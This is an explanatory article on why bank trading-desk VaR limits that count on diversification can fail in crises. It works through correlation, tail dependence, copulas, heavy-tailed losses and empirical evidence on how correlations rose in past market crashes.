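# How crisis correlation defeats bank trading limits built on diversification

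## How banks divide a firm-wide risk limit among trading desks

Large banks divide their trading in bonds, shares, currencies, commodities and derivatives among trading desks. A bank limits the risk that each desk may take and the risk of the whole firm. At many banks the desk limits add up to much more than the firm's limit. Risk managers permit this because they expect some desks to gain, or at least to lose little, on days when others lose heavily. In August 2007 and in the financial crisis of 2008, many positions lost money together, so a firm's losses could far exceed what it had planned for even if every desk stayed within its limit.

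### From the board to the desk

The Basel Committee's *Definition of trading desk*, part of the international rules on bank capital, describes a desk as a group of traders or trading accounts that carries out a well-defined business strategy within a clear risk management structure. One desk might trade US government bonds and another the shares of European companies. Each desk has one or two head traders and written mandates for its traders. Senior management must review the desk's limits at least once a year, and the bank must prepare a daily report on the desk's exposures and any breaches of its limits.

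The *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), issued by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, start with a bank's risk capacity, the most risk it could carry before breaching its capital, liquidity or other constraints. The bank's board of directors approves a risk appetite, the amount of risk the bank is willing to take within that capacity. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer then turn the appetite into limits for the business lines. Under the guidance, they should also consider how risks in different business lines might compound one another.

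*Cross-Asset Limit Allocation of Trading Desks* (Bräuning, Du and Stein, 2026) traces how banks divide risk limits, using data that US supervisors collected between 2016 and 2023 on 1,114 desks at 16 banks. The bank allots risk to its trading unit, the trading unit divides it among asset classes such as equities or government bonds, and each asset class's share is divided among desks. For individual traders within a desk, O'Reilly's *Trading Risk* describes position sizes that a trader may hold without approval, sizes that need a risk manager's approval and sizes that need the desk head's. The whole chain from bank to trader is called the limit hierarchy.

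Desks in different asset classes compete for room within the firm-wide limit. When a bank shuts its municipal bond desks, for example, that business becomes more profitable for its rivals, and they want to do more of it. Bräuning and colleagues used such closures to study how banks make room for the extra trading. After a one-standard-deviation increase in closures at other banks, banks raised their own limits in the affected asset class by about 15% and cut their limits in other classes by about 14%.

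Li, Petrasek and Tian (2025), in *Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market*, explain that banks limit individual desks as well as the whole firm because traders share in the profits but do not have to absorb large losses, which gives them a reason to gamble with the bank's money. The bank's risk managers therefore set each desk's limit and check its use every day. Loosening a limit typically takes several layers of approval.

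### Value at risk and correlation

Banks state many of these limits in value at risk, or VaR, the loss that a desk should exceed only with a small stated probability over a stated period. Suppose a bank calculates what a desk's current holdings would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days, and finds that the loss would have been more than $2 million on five of them, or 1%. The desk's one-day VaR at the 99% level is then $2 million. If its VaR limit were $3 million, the desk could take more risk. VaR does not show how large the five worst losses were. A related measure, expected shortfall, is meant to account for their size.

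Correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two results move together on average. Suppose two desks each make or lose $1 million a day, with equal chances. If their results match on 60 days out of 100 and are opposite on the other 40, their correlation is 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2. Matching every day would give 1, and matching on half the days would give 0. Because correlation is an average, two desks can have a low correlation over a year and still suffer their extreme losses together, which the next section calls tail dependence.

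### Adding up the desks

To get from the desks' VaRs to the firm's, the textbook method uses one formula:

firm VaR = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ × VaRᵢ × VaRⱼ )

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the results of desk i and desk j. The sum includes every pair of desks in both orders, and each desk once with itself, where the correlation is 1. The formula comes from the rule for the variance of a sum. If results are normally distributed with a mean of zero, VaR is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 2.33 at the 99% level, so the rule for combining standard deviations also applies to VaR.

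The formula is exact when the desks' results are jointly normal with zero mean. It also holds for the wider family of elliptical distributions, some of which have much fatter tails, because any combination of desks still has the same shape of distribution as a single desk. Straßberger (2006), in *Risk Limit Systems and Capital Allocation in Financial Institutions*, builds a system of limits on the normal version but concedes that its assumptions often fail in practice, especially for options.

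Outside the elliptical family, the formula can understate the combined VaR. Suppose a trader sells a put option, which insures the buyer against a fall in a share price, and has a 4% chance of losing money over the period. The 95% VaR of that position is zero, as Dresel, Härtl and Johanning note in *Risk Capital Allocation using Value at Risk Limits*. If two desks each sell such an option, on unrelated shares, the chance that at least one of them loses money is 7.8%. The pair then has a positive VaR if the loss is sizeable, but the formula gives zero because each desk's VaR is zero.

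The rest of the argument uses a simple example, a bank with ten desks of equal size and a firm-wide VaR limit of 100. Its risk managers assume a correlation of 0.2 between any two desks. If each desk has a VaR of v, the formula contains ten terms for the desks with themselves and ninety for the pairs, so the firm's VaR is v × √(10 + 90 × 0.2), or about 5.29v. Setting this equal to 100 gives each desk a limit of about 18.9.

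Ten such limits add up to 189, which is 89 more than the firm's limit of 100. This 89 is the diversification benefit, the difference between the sum of the desks' measured risks and the firm's measured risk. The benefit shrinks if the correlation between desks rises above 0.2, and ten desks at their limits would then take the firm past 100.

A gap of that size is ordinary. Jorion (2007), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, compared the volatility of eleven US banks' total trading revenue with the volatilities of its parts (fixed income, currencies, equities and commodities) from 1995 to 2003. The parts' volatilities added up to 174% of the total's on average, ranging from 125% at Mellon to 275% at State Street. Perold, whose figures Dresel and colleagues cite, found a larger effect at a New York investment bank with twenty trading businesses, where the risk capital for the whole bank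 was 29.8% of the sum of the businesses' separate requirements. If the twenty businesses had been of equal size, that would imply an average correlation of about 0.04.

JPMorgan Chase put the average one-day VaR of its investment bank's trading in 2025 at $35 million for fixed income, $9 million for foreign exchange, $17 million for equities and $24 million for commodities and other risks. These sum to $85 million, but the VaR of the whole was $34 million, and the bank reports the $51 million difference as a diversification benefit. These figures are only loosely comparable with those for the ten desks, because JPMorgan Chase splits VaR by type of risk and simulates it from the past twelve months of market moves instead of using the formula. Still, four uncorrelated risks of those sizes would combine to about $47 million, so the lower total suggests that the risks were, on balance, offsetting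 one another.

A year earlier, in 2024, the separate risks summed to $65 million and the total was $33 million. The sum then grew by $20 million in a year while the total grew by $1 million, so someone who watched only the total would have missed almost all of the increase.

### Why banks accept the gap

A bank could avoid all this by giving each of the ten desks a limit of 10, so that the desk limits add up to the firm's limit of 100. Dresel and colleagues report that certain banks do ignore correlation when they set desk limits, which leaves them a reserve for the worst case. But if every desk reached its limit and the true correlation were 0.2, the firm's VaR would be 53, leaving nearly half of the risk the board had approved unused.

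Desks rarely reach their limits. In the data of Bräuning and colleagues, the median desk used only about a quarter of its VaR limit, and desks used more than two-thirds in just over 5% of monthly observations. If each of the ten desks with limits of 18.9 used a quarter of its limit, the firm's VaR would be 25. The desks' VaRs would sum to 47, so the firm's VaR would stay under 100 even if their losses were perfectly correlated. On an ordinary day, low use of limits therefore protects the bank at least as much as low correlation does.

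A bank can probably rely on that less than the median suggests. Li and colleagues stress that VaR rises when markets become more volatile, even if a desk does not trade. A general rise in volatility therefore pushes many desks towards their limits in the same week. But when their limit use doubled, desks that trade US government bonds held back, reducing the change in their net positions by about 10% over the following week. In O'Reilly's account, a risk manager also expects traders to use their limits and asks for an explanation when they consistently don't, because a seat on a trading desk is expensive.

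In 84% of the monthly observations in the supervisory data, a desk's limit did not change. A limit therefore tends to keep reflecting the correlation that risk managers assumed when they set it, even though markets and traders' positions change every day.

### Correlation of returns and correlation of positions

The 0.2 in the example is a correlation between desks' results. As Jorion sets out, the money a desk makes or loses on an asset equals the size of its position multiplied by the asset's return. Two desks can therefore lose together because their markets fell together or because their traders had taken similar positions. A bank can estimate the correlation of market returns from price history, with some error, but it has no comparable history for the positions its traders will choose next month.

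Suppose each of the ten desks trades a single market, the correlation between any two of those markets is 0.2, and every desk is at its limit of 18.9. If all ten desks have bought (are "long"), the firm's VaR is 100. If five have bought and five have sold short, betting on a fall, it is only 53. If the five short desks then switched to long positions of the same size, the firm's risk would nearly double without breaching any limit.

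When traders hold more than one asset, the correlation between their results depends on the size of each position as well as its direction. Dresel and colleagues describe one trader who deals in two shares and another who holds a third. They fix the correlations between the shares at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, yet the correlation between the two traders' results still ranges from 0 to 0.65, depending on the first trader's positions. If both traders only buy, it stays between 0.5 and about 0.65. Values near zero arise when the first trader buys one share and sells the other short.

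The gap of 89 is safe only if both correlations stay low. A bank that has watched its desks offset one another for years may attribute this to the markets, even though much of it came from traders who happened to disagree.

Dresel and colleagues call the independence of traders' decisions perhaps the most crucial assumption in their model. They defend it by arguing that clients start most trades, for their own reasons. That defence seems fair for quiet markets but weaker for a crisis, when clients may all want the same thing. In March 2020, according to Li and colleagues, foreign central banks and mutual funds rushed to sell US government bonds, and dealers faced one-sided selling pressure. The episode concerns only one market, but it shows that client trades can align traders' positions when they are supposed to keep them independent.

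### Setting limits before anyone knows the positions

Trading is too fast for a central office to check every trade against all the others before approving it, so researchers have looked for rules that work when the positions are unknown in advance. Dresel and colleagues simulated 20,000 days at a bank with thirty traders and a total VaR limit of €3 million. They modelled the shares' volatilities and correlations on the German stock index. Each trader dealt in one share, always used their full individual limit, and chose independently whether to buy or sell short. The traders' forecasts were right 55% of the time.

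The limits had to hold even on a day when all thirty traders bet in the same direction. Given the correlations between the shares, the individual limits could total €5.04 million against a firm-wide limit of €3 million, a gap like the one between 189 and 100. The traders never all bet in the same direction on the same day. Their positions used 31.38% of the €3 million on average and 81% on the most extreme day.

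The unused capacity reduced profit. If a central office could have learned each trader's direction every morning and scaled the positions to fill the limit exactly, the average daily profit would have been about €545,000 instead of €180,000, though its standard deviation would also have roughly tripled. The proposed workable substitute is a "treasurer" who trades last, adding up the thirty traders' positions and then buying or selling a stock index until the bank's VaR is exactly €3 million. This doubled the average profit to €363,000.

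They then multiplied every trader's limit by 2.5 and relied on the treasurer to reduce the total on days when it was too high. Profit rose to €485,000, but on the worst of these days the traders' combined VaR reached €6.07 million, about twice what the bank allowed, before the treasurer stepped in. The treasurer can reduce risk only with an instrument correlated with the traders' holdings. At a correlation of 0.8, the treasurer can bring the traders' VaR down to €3 million only if it starts at €5 million or less, and at a correlation of zero the treasurer cannot reduce it at all.

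The enlarged limits depend more on correlation than the original ones do. The original limits hold even if all the traders bet the same way, and fail only if the shares themselves become more closely correlated. The enlarged limits also depend on a reliable estimate of how the index moves with the traders' book, and on the treasurer being able to trade large amounts immediately.

Straßberger found a similar conflict analytically. When the correlations between portfolios are unstable or unknown, a bank has to compromise between using its risk capital fully and observing its limits strictly. Dresel and colleagues had avoided this problem by assuming constant correlations between shares, an assumption they list among the questions still open. They also warn that their system prevents overshooting only in normal business conditions. In a worst case, they write, correlations between all assets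 typically converge to one.

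## What the mathematics says about desks losing together

### The ten desks in a crisis

With every desk at its limit of 18.9, the firm's VaR is 18.9 × √(10 + 90ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two of the ten desks. The VaR is 100 at the assumed correlation of 0.2, 140 at 0.5 and about 171 at 0.8. If the correlations converged to one, it would reach 189, the sum of the desk limits. At 0.8 the bank has lost four-fifths of its diversification benefit, even though every desk has kept the same positions and stayed within its limit.

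Markets also move further each day in a crisis. If volatility doubles before the desks can cut their positions, each desk's VaR doubles to 37.8, and the firm's VaR doubles too, whatever the correlation.

| Correlation between desks | Firm VaR, volatility unchanged | Firm VaR, volatility doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 171 | 342 |
| 1 | 189 | 378 |

In this example, doubled volatility does more damage than perfect correlation, taking the firm to 200 even if the correlation stays at 0.2. When volatility doubles and the correlation also rises to 0.8, the firm ends up 242 above its limit. Volatility alone would account for 100 of that and correlation alone for 71. The other 71 arises because the two effects multiply.

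A rise in correlation can only take away the diversification that the bank had counted on, so its effect has a ceiling, here a factor of 1.89, while the effect of a rise in volatility has none. The ceiling would be 1.74 for the average bank in Jorion's data and about 3.4 for the New York investment bank in Perold's figures, so a rise in correlation could hurt the New York bank more than a doubling of volatility would.

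Desk limits also respond differently to volatility and correlation. When volatility doubles, each desk's VaR rises to 37.8 against a limit of 18.9, and the risk managers can order cuts. A VaR based on the last 500 days takes a while to reach that level, because the more volatile days enter the sample one at a time. Rising correlation is the smaller danger in the table, but it leaves every desk's VaR unchanged, so only a calculation for the whole firm can detect it.

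All of this assumes that every desk uses its full limit. If each used a quarter of its limit, as the median desk does, even the worst figure in the table would be about 94.

### Extreme losses on the same day

So far the correlation has been a single number that jumps in a crisis. But desks can also suffer their worst losses together when the correlation never changes. The usual measure of this is tail dependence, which Malevergne and Sornette (2018), in *Hedging Extreme Co-Movements*, define for losses as

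λ = lim P( Xᵢ < Fᵢ⁻¹(u) | Xⱼ < Fⱼ⁻¹(u) ), as u → 0

Here Xᵢ is the result of desk i, and Fᵢ⁻¹(u) is the level that Xᵢ falls below with probability u. At u = 1%, the expression is the chance that desk i has one of its worst 1% of days, given that desk j has one of its own. Tail dependence is the value this chance approaches as u shrinks toward zero.

If two desks' results are jointly normal with any correlation below 1, the chance that the second desk loses at least as much as the first shrinks towards zero as the first desk's loss grows. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and the first desk loses x standard deviations. The second then loses 0.3x on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 around that average, so it must lose another 0.7x to match the first. When x is 2.33, a loss each desk exceeds 1% of the time, the chance of a match is about 4.4%. When x is 5, it is about 1 in 8,000.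 The chance falls because the 0.7x gap grows with x while the second desk's own variation stays the same size.

Student t distributions are bell-shaped like the normal distribution but have fatter tails, which get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, gets smaller. Malevergne and Sornette describe how asset returns with this distribution can arise. Each day, the same random volatility multiplies every asset's normally distributed return. If the inverse square of that volatility follows a chi-squared distribution, the resulting returns follow a Student t distribution.

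A very large loss at one desk then suggests that the day's volatility is high. The second desk trades in the same volatile market, so it is also more likely to have an extreme result. The desks' worst losses will cluster even if their correlation is 0.3 on both quiet and volatile days, so someone who looks only for a jump in correlation would miss the clustering.

For two Student t results with the same degrees of freedom, the tail dependence is

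λ = 2 t_{ν+1}( −√( (ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) ) )

where t_{ν+1}(x) is the probability that a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom falls below x. Take ν = 4 and ρ = 0.3. The expression under the root is 5 × 0.7 / 1.3, or 2.69, and its square root is 1.64. A Student t variable with five degrees of freedom falls below −1.64 with probability 0.081, so λ is about 0.16. With ten degrees of freedom and the same correlation it would be only about 0.03.

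The limit describes losses more extreme than any bank will observe, so the table uses levels that matter in practice. It shows how likely one desk is to have a loss of the stated rarity, given that the other has one.

| How the two desks' results are related | 1-in-100 loss | 1-in-1,000 loss | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Normal, correlation 0.3 | 5.6% | 1.5% | 0 |
| Student t (ν = 4), correlation 0 | 9.5% | 8.1% | 7.6% |
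| Student t (ν = 4), correlation 0.3 | 19% | 17% | 16% |

If two desks are independent and each has a large loss on 1% of days, both will have one on the same day about once in 40 years, assuming 250 trading days a year. If their returns are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, this happens about every seven years. With a joint Student t distribution and the same correlation, it happens about every two years. Even uncorrelated returns with a joint Student t distribution produce these shared losses more often than normal returns with a correlation of 0.3.

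A bank would struggle to tell from its own records which row applies to it. Over 500 days it should expect about 0.3 joint losses under the normal model and about one under the t model with the same correlation. If the t model is right and the days are independent, the bank still has a nearly 40% chance of seeing none.

The square-root formula still holds under tail dependence of this kind, because the joint Student t distribution belongs to the elliptical family. Ten such desks with limits of 18.9 and a correlation of 0.2 still have a combined 99% VaR of 100. The firm would therefore report the same VaR and be within the same limits whether the desks' results were jointly normal or jointly Student t with four degrees of freedom, but its 1-in-1,000 loss would be 133 in the first case and 191 in the second.

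### Copulas

The t model changes two things at once, the size of each desk's extreme losses and how often those losses coincide. A copula lets a risk manager handle them separately. First replace each result by its percentile in that desk's own distribution, so that a day on the edge of the desk's worst 1% becomes 0.01. The copula is the joint distribution of these percentiles. By a theorem of Abe Sklar, it links the two desks' separate distributions F and G to their joint distribution H:

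H(x, y) = C( F(x), G(y) )

If the desks are independent, C(u, v) is u × v, so C(0.01, 0.01) is 0.0001, or one day in 10,000. It is about 0.00056 with the normal copula and a correlation of 0.3, and about 0.0019 with the t copula used above. A risk manager can give each desk whatever loss distribution fits its records and then choose the copula. If the risk manager combines fat-tailed desks with a normal copula, each desk can lose enormous sums, but the model still has zero tail dependence, so it treats the desks' largest losses as almost unrelated.

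Some copulas treat losses and gains differently. Cherubini and Neri (2018) list several in *Value-at-Risk Diversification of α-stable Risks*. These copulas can be compared at the same Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of days between which the two desks' results moved in the same direction, minus the share between which they moved in opposite directions. At a tau of 0.2, a normal copula (with a correlation of about 0.3) has no tail dependence. The Clayton copula has a tail dependence of 0.25 for losses and zero for gains, and the Gumbel copula has zero for losses and about 0.26 for gains. A bank could easily confuse the three using data from a quiet year.

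The normal copula has been popular partly because it needs only correlations. *Risk Aggregation and Diversification* (2023) says that a joint normal distribution can fit a dataset well as a whole but is usually a poor choice for estimating the chance of simultaneous extremes. It attributes the model's appeal to the mistaken belief that correlations are enough to describe dependence, and says the standard formula for adding up capital requirements rests on the same belief.

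The t copula is symmetric between joint gains and joint losses. Once its degrees of freedom are fixed, two pairs of desks can differ in tail dependence only if they differ in correlation. Demarta and McNeil (2005), in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, constructed more flexible skewed and grouped versions.

### What correlation leaves out

*Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 2010) is the classic warning about these problems. Correlation is a natural measure for normal and other elliptical risks, but it can mislead badly outside that family. For example, the correlation and each desk's own loss distribution are not enough to determine how often the desks suffer extreme losses together.

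A model with one common factor makes this concrete. Suppose each desk's result is the sum of a general market movement and a part of the desk's own, and that the desk's own part has four times the variance of the market part. The correlation between any two desks is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, as in the ten-desk bank. Malevergne and Sornette's formulas show that the tail dependence can still be almost anything:

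- If the desk's own part has the fatter tail, tail dependence is zero, because the largest losses nearly always have a local cause.
- If the market part has the fatter tail, tail dependence is 1, because far enough out nearly every extreme loss comes from the market.
- If both parts follow Student t distributions with four degrees of freedom, tail dependence is 1 / (1 + 2⁴), or about 0.06. The shared-volatility model with the same correlation and degrees of freedom gives about 0.13.

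The value of 1 can mislead, since a market factor with a slightly fatter tail may dominate only at losses far beyond the 99% level. But a common factor that is usually small and occasionally enormous, such as a nationwide fall in house prices, fits the description quite well, and it would contribute little to a correlation estimated in good years.

Because extreme days are rare, Malevergne and Sornette also used the factor model to estimate the tail dependence between twelve large US stocks and the S&P 500 index from 1991 to 2000. Their estimates for losses ranged from 0.04 for Philip Morris and Texaco to 0.17 for Texas Instruments. A portfolio of the four stocks with the lowest values had only one large fall at the same time as the index, while a portfolio of the four with the highest values had several.

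Yan, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Cross-sectional Learning of Extremal Dependence among Financial Assets*, built a model in which separate parameters govern correlation and tail dependence. They simulated ten million pairs of returns for each setting and examined the 1-in-1,000 losses. Changing one parameter moved the chance that one asset suffers such a loss when the other does from nearly 0 to nearly 1, while the correlation barely changed.

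### When perfect correlation is not the worst case

If the desks' results are jointly elliptical, 189 is the most that the ten-desk bank's VaR could reach at unchanged volatility. Without that condition, the bank's VaR can exceed the sum of the desks' VaRs, so a second pitfall is to treat 189 as the maximum in every case.

Take two bonds, each of which has a 4% chance of default and loses 100 if it defaults. Like the put options in the previous section, each bond has a 95% VaR of zero. But if the defaults are independent, the pair has a 95% VaR of 100, because the chance of at least one default is 7.84%.

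Now suppose that the bonds always default together, so that their correlation is 1. The chance of any loss falls back to 4% and the pair's VaR returns to zero, although the bank now loses 200 when they default. The VaR already drops to zero when the correlation between the defaults reaches about 0.74. Perfect correlation concentrates the losses in fewer days, and the VaR reflects only that drop in frequency. A later section recalculates the example with expected shortfall.

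If each of the ten desks held one such bond, with independent defaults, every desk would report a 95% VaR of zero. The chance of two or more defaults is 5.8%, so the firm's VaR would be 200. Desk VaR limits, however tight, would not constrain these positions.

Diversification fails to reduce VaR for these two bonds at the 95% confidence level, but it does reduce it at 99%. At 99%, each bond has a VaR of 100, so the separate VaRs sum to 200. If the bonds default independently, the pair has a VaR of only 100, because the chance of both defaulting is 0.16%.

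The firm's VaR still has a ceiling, because it cannot exceed the firm's expected shortfall at the same level, which cannot exceed the sum of the desks' expected shortfalls. If each of the ten desks has normal results and a 99% VaR of 18.9, the ceiling is about 217. For desks with the same VaR but Student t results with four degrees of freedom, it is about 263. These ceilings allow for every possible copula, and a real bank is unlikely to come near them. But both are above 189, the sum of the desks' VaRs, so adding up the desk limits is a slightly less cautious rule than it looks.

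A textbook by McNeil, Embrechts and Frey, which Actuarial Review summarises, lists three situations in which a portfolio's VaR can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts: an unusual, highly asymmetric form of dependence; very skewed losses, as with the bonds; and very heavy tails, which have attracted most of the recent theoretical work.

### Losses with very heavy tails

For many heavy-tailed losses, the chance of losing more than x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α), where α is the tail index. A Student t distribution has a tail index equal to its degrees of freedom. A smaller index means a heavier tail, and at an index of 1 or below the average loss is infinite because rare, very large losses outweigh all the others.

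Embrechts, Lambrigger and Wüthrich revisit an example with a tail index of 1/2, in which two independent losses each exceed x with probability 1/√x. Each has a 99% VaR of 10,000, since 1/√10,000 is 1%. The chance that their sum exceeds x is 2√(x − 1)/x, which falls to 1% only at about 40,000. The pair's VaR is therefore about twice the sum of the individual VaRs, even though the losses are independent.

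This happens because the larger of the two losses makes up nearly all of the total. Holding two such risks gives the bank two chances of a catastrophic loss, and a small loss on one position does not reduce a catastrophic loss on the other.

In simulations, Cherubini and Neri found that the copula with more tail dependence did less damage to diversification, the opposite of what one would expect, and they called this a puzzle. They drew a million pairs of losses for each setting from the α-stable family, a set of distributions with α between 0 and 2 in which 2 is the normal case. They then divided the pair's VaR at the 5% level by the sum of the two separate VaRs, so a ratio above 1 means that diversification has failed. With α at 0.6 and a Kendall's tau of zero, the ratio was 1.59 under the normal copula and 1.40 under a t copula with five degrees of freedom, which has more tail dependence.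 With α at 0.2, the ratios were 15.9 and 11.0 respectively.

As with the bonds, part of the explanation is that fewer days have a catastrophe when catastrophes coincide. The t copula also makes a huge loss on one position more likely to coincide with a huge gain on the other, and the two then cancel.

If two independent losses have the same distribution with tail index α, the ratio of their combined value-at-risk to the sum of their separate values-at-risk approaches 2^(1/α − 1) far out in the tail. If the losses instead share one random volatility, as in the Student t model, and have no tendency to move in the same direction, their joint distribution is elliptical and the ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71, at every tail index. The two ratios are equal at α = 2, which suggests that shared volatility weakens diversification far out in the tail only when α is above 2.

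| Tail index | Ratio, independent losses | Ratio, shared volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Shared volatility makes diversification work worse when the index is above 2, as intuition suggests, but better when it is below 2, where the variance is infinite. Cherubini and Neri's results for normal losses are consistent with this. More tail dependence lowered the ratio at the 10% level but raised it at the 1% level, which is nearer to where banks set their limits.

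### Recent theory on infinite-mean losses

Several papers in 2025 and 2026 showed that diversification can fail at every confidence level when losses have infinite means. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) study this property in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*. When it holds, the VaR of the combined losses is at least the sum of their separate VaRs, whether the level is 10%, 95% or 99.9%. Independent losses of the kind in the last example have this property whenever their tail indices are 1 or less, even if the indices differ. If the property also holds for every way of dividing money among the risks, the best choice is to put all the money into one of them.

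Because the diversified portfolio in this case is more likely than the single risk to exceed any given loss, *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) concludes that anyone who prefers smaller losses should choose the single risk, whatever their attitude to risk. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) offers an interpretation of the result. Diversification ordinarily helps by pulling the outcome towards its average, but when the average loss is infinite, that pull is towards larger losses.

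Chen and colleagues also prove a sharp limit on the result. If the losses have finite means, the property can hold only when they are perfectly dependent, and then the VaR of the whole simply equals the sum. The argument is short:

1. Expected shortfall is an average of VaRs over the worst levels, so if VaR exceeds or equals the sum of its parts at every level, expected shortfall must do so too.
2. The expected shortfall of the whole can never be more than the sum of the parts, so the two must be equal.
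3. Equality at every level is possible only if all the losses rise and fall together.

*VaR at Its Extremes* (2025) adds that, when losses are bounded on one side, a portfolio with the property needs at least two components with infinite means, unless its VaR is merely additive.

A bank can still be unsafe when its losses have a finite mean, because the theorem only rules out failure at all levels at once, and a bank sets its limits at one level. If each of the two losses in the 1/√x example were capped at a million, their means would be finite, but the 99% VaR would still be 10,000 for each and about 40,000 for the pair, because VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond it.

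### Which results apply to trading desks

Most trading positions have much lighter tails than that. Estimates of the tail index for daily share returns generally fall between 3 and 5, which implies that the returns have a finite mean and variance. Infinite-mean models come mostly from outside trading. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) cites earthquake losses and the returns on some technological innovations. Cherubini and Neri add some operational losses, a category that includes fraud and failed systems. Banks suffer operational losses, but a desk's VaR limit does not govern them. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, advise great caution with standard methods whenever an infinite mean cannot be excluded. That advice seems sensible for insurers and less pressing for a desk that trades government bonds.

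Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Subadditivity Re–Examined* that, in most practical applications, the VaR of a portfolio does not exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. They later proved in *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (2012) that this holds far enough into the tail for a broad class of fat-tailed returns, including dependent ones. So for desks that trade shares or currencies outright, 189 is a reasonable upper figure for the ten-desk bank at unchanged volatility, though it is still far above the 100 that the board approved.

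Even this result can fail in practice because of how banks calculate VaR. The published version (2013) of the same paper shows that VaR from historical simulation can exceed the sum of its parts when the true VaR does not. With 500 days of data, a 99% VaR depends on about five observations, so one unusual day can make a tail look much fatter than it is. Fitting a smooth curve to the extreme losses greatly reduced the number of cases in which the estimated VaR wrongly exceeded the sum of its parts.

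The two-bond example is more troubling for a trading bank than the infinite-mean theorems, because desks do hold positions that earn a little on most days and lose a lot on rare ones. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% helps with those two bonds, but not much over a shorter horizon. If the 4% is the chance of default over a year, the chance on any one trading day is about 0.016%. A desk could hold 61 such bonds with independent defaults, and the chance of at least one default tomorrow would still be just under 1%, so its one-day 99% VaR would be zero, leaving aside ordinary price movements. Two such desks, each with a VaR of zero, would have a combined VaR of 100.

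## What market data show about correlation in crises

Correlations between risky assets usually rise in a crisis, but the averages stay well below one, and in 2008 US government bonds gained while shares fell. Traders exaggerate when they say that all correlations go to one in a crisis, which would take the ten-desk bank's VaR to 189.

### How far correlations rose

After the US crash of October 1987, the average correlation between twelve large stock markets rose from 0.23 to 0.39 in weekly data, according to a study by Lee and Kim that Forbes and Rigobon (1999) cite in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*. Forbes and Rigobon's own main case is the Hong Kong crash of October 1997. They compared Hong Kong with 27 other stock markets, using two-day average returns because the markets open at different hours. Hong Kong's average correlation with the others rose from 0.20 in the 21 months before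 the crash to 0.53 in the month after it began.

That average covers a wide range. Hong Kong's correlation with Germany rose from 0.38 to 0.90, which nearly fits the saying. Its correlation reached only 0.15 with Taiwan and fell from 0.02 to −0.39 with the United States.

Correlations in bond markets also rose in 1998, after Russia defaulted. Loretan and English (2000), in *Evaluating changes in correlations during periods of high market volatility*, quote an official study of yield spreads, the extra yield that investors demand on riskier bonds. The average correlation between changes in these spreads was 0.11 in the first half of the year and 0.37 after the default. By late October it was back at about 0.12, so a bank that reviewed its correlations once a year could have missed the rise.

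*Shocks in financial markets, price expectation, and damped harmonic oscillators* (2011) reports an average correlation between national stock indices of 0.46 in the 2008 crisis, compared with 0.32 in 1987, 0.36 in 1998 and 0.30 in 2001. If the correlation between the ten desks rose from 0.2 to 0.46 at unchanged volatility, the firm's VaR would be about 135. The bank would have lost 40% of its diversification benefit, which is serious.

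*Financial Crisis in the Framework of Non-zero Temperature Balance Theory* (2022) compared correlations between individual stocks in calm periods with those in the ten weeks from 1 October 2008 and the ten weeks from 29 January 2020. The average was near zero in the calm periods and clearly positive in both crises. An average near zero is oddly low, since stocks within one country usually move together more than national indices do. The direction of the change is therefore probably more reliable than the levels.

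Risk managers could use rising correlation as an early warning if it came before rising volatility. *Correlation of financial markets in times of crisis* (2011) suggests that this happened in 2008, when high correlation between world stock markets seemed to precede high volatility. But the calculation uses moving windows of 100 days within a single year, and only two such windows fit in a year without overlapping, which is too little data to support an early-warning rule.

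### Why volatile periods raise measured correlation

Suppose that when Hong Kong's market moves by 1%, Frankfurt's tends to move by 0.3% in the same direction, and that Frankfurt's also moves for reasons of its own. If Hong Kong becomes much more volatile and nothing else changes, a larger share of Frankfurt's movement will come from Hong Kong. The measured correlation between the two markets then rises, even though Frankfurt responds to Hong Kong as it did before.

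Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997) worked out the size of this effect for jointly normal returns in *Pitfalls in tests for changes in correlations*. Their formula can be written as

measured correlation = ρ / √( ρ² + (1 − ρ²) / k )

Here ρ is the true correlation, and k is the variance of the first market's returns in the chosen sample divided by their usual variance. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the sample has ten times the usual variance, ρ² is 0.09 and (1 − ρ²) / k is 0.091. The square root of their sum is 0.425, so the measured correlation is 0.3 / 0.425, or 0.71. As k grows, the measured correlation approaches one for any positive ρ, so arithmetic explains part of the traders' saying.

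Measured correlation also falls in quiet periods, which may matter more when a bank sets its limits. Loretan and English simulated 2.5 million quarters of 60 trading days with a true correlation of 0.5. In quarters with about the usual variance, the median measured correlation was 0.50. It was 0.61 when the variance was 1.7 to 1.9 times the usual level, and 0.36 when it was 0.3 to 0.5 times. A bank that estimates correlations in a quiet period will therefore tend to overstate its diversification benefit, even if the true correlation stays the same.

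They then tested the idea on the German and British stock indices, using daily returns from 1991 to mid-1999. They drew random 60-day samples from the actual returns to estimate the correlation to expect at each level of volatility. Only a few of the 34 actual quarters fell outside the 90% band, and the turbulent autumn of 1998 fitted the general pattern.

Forbes and Rigobon used the same reasoning to correct earlier studies of contagion, which they define as a significant rise in the correlation between markets after a shock to one of them. The correction reduced the number of markets showing contagion from Hong Kong in 1997 from 15 of 27 to only one, Italy, and lowered the average correlation during the turmoil from 0.53 to 0.32. They found similar results for the 1987 crash and Mexico's 1994 currency crisis, and concluded that these markets had been closely linked all along.

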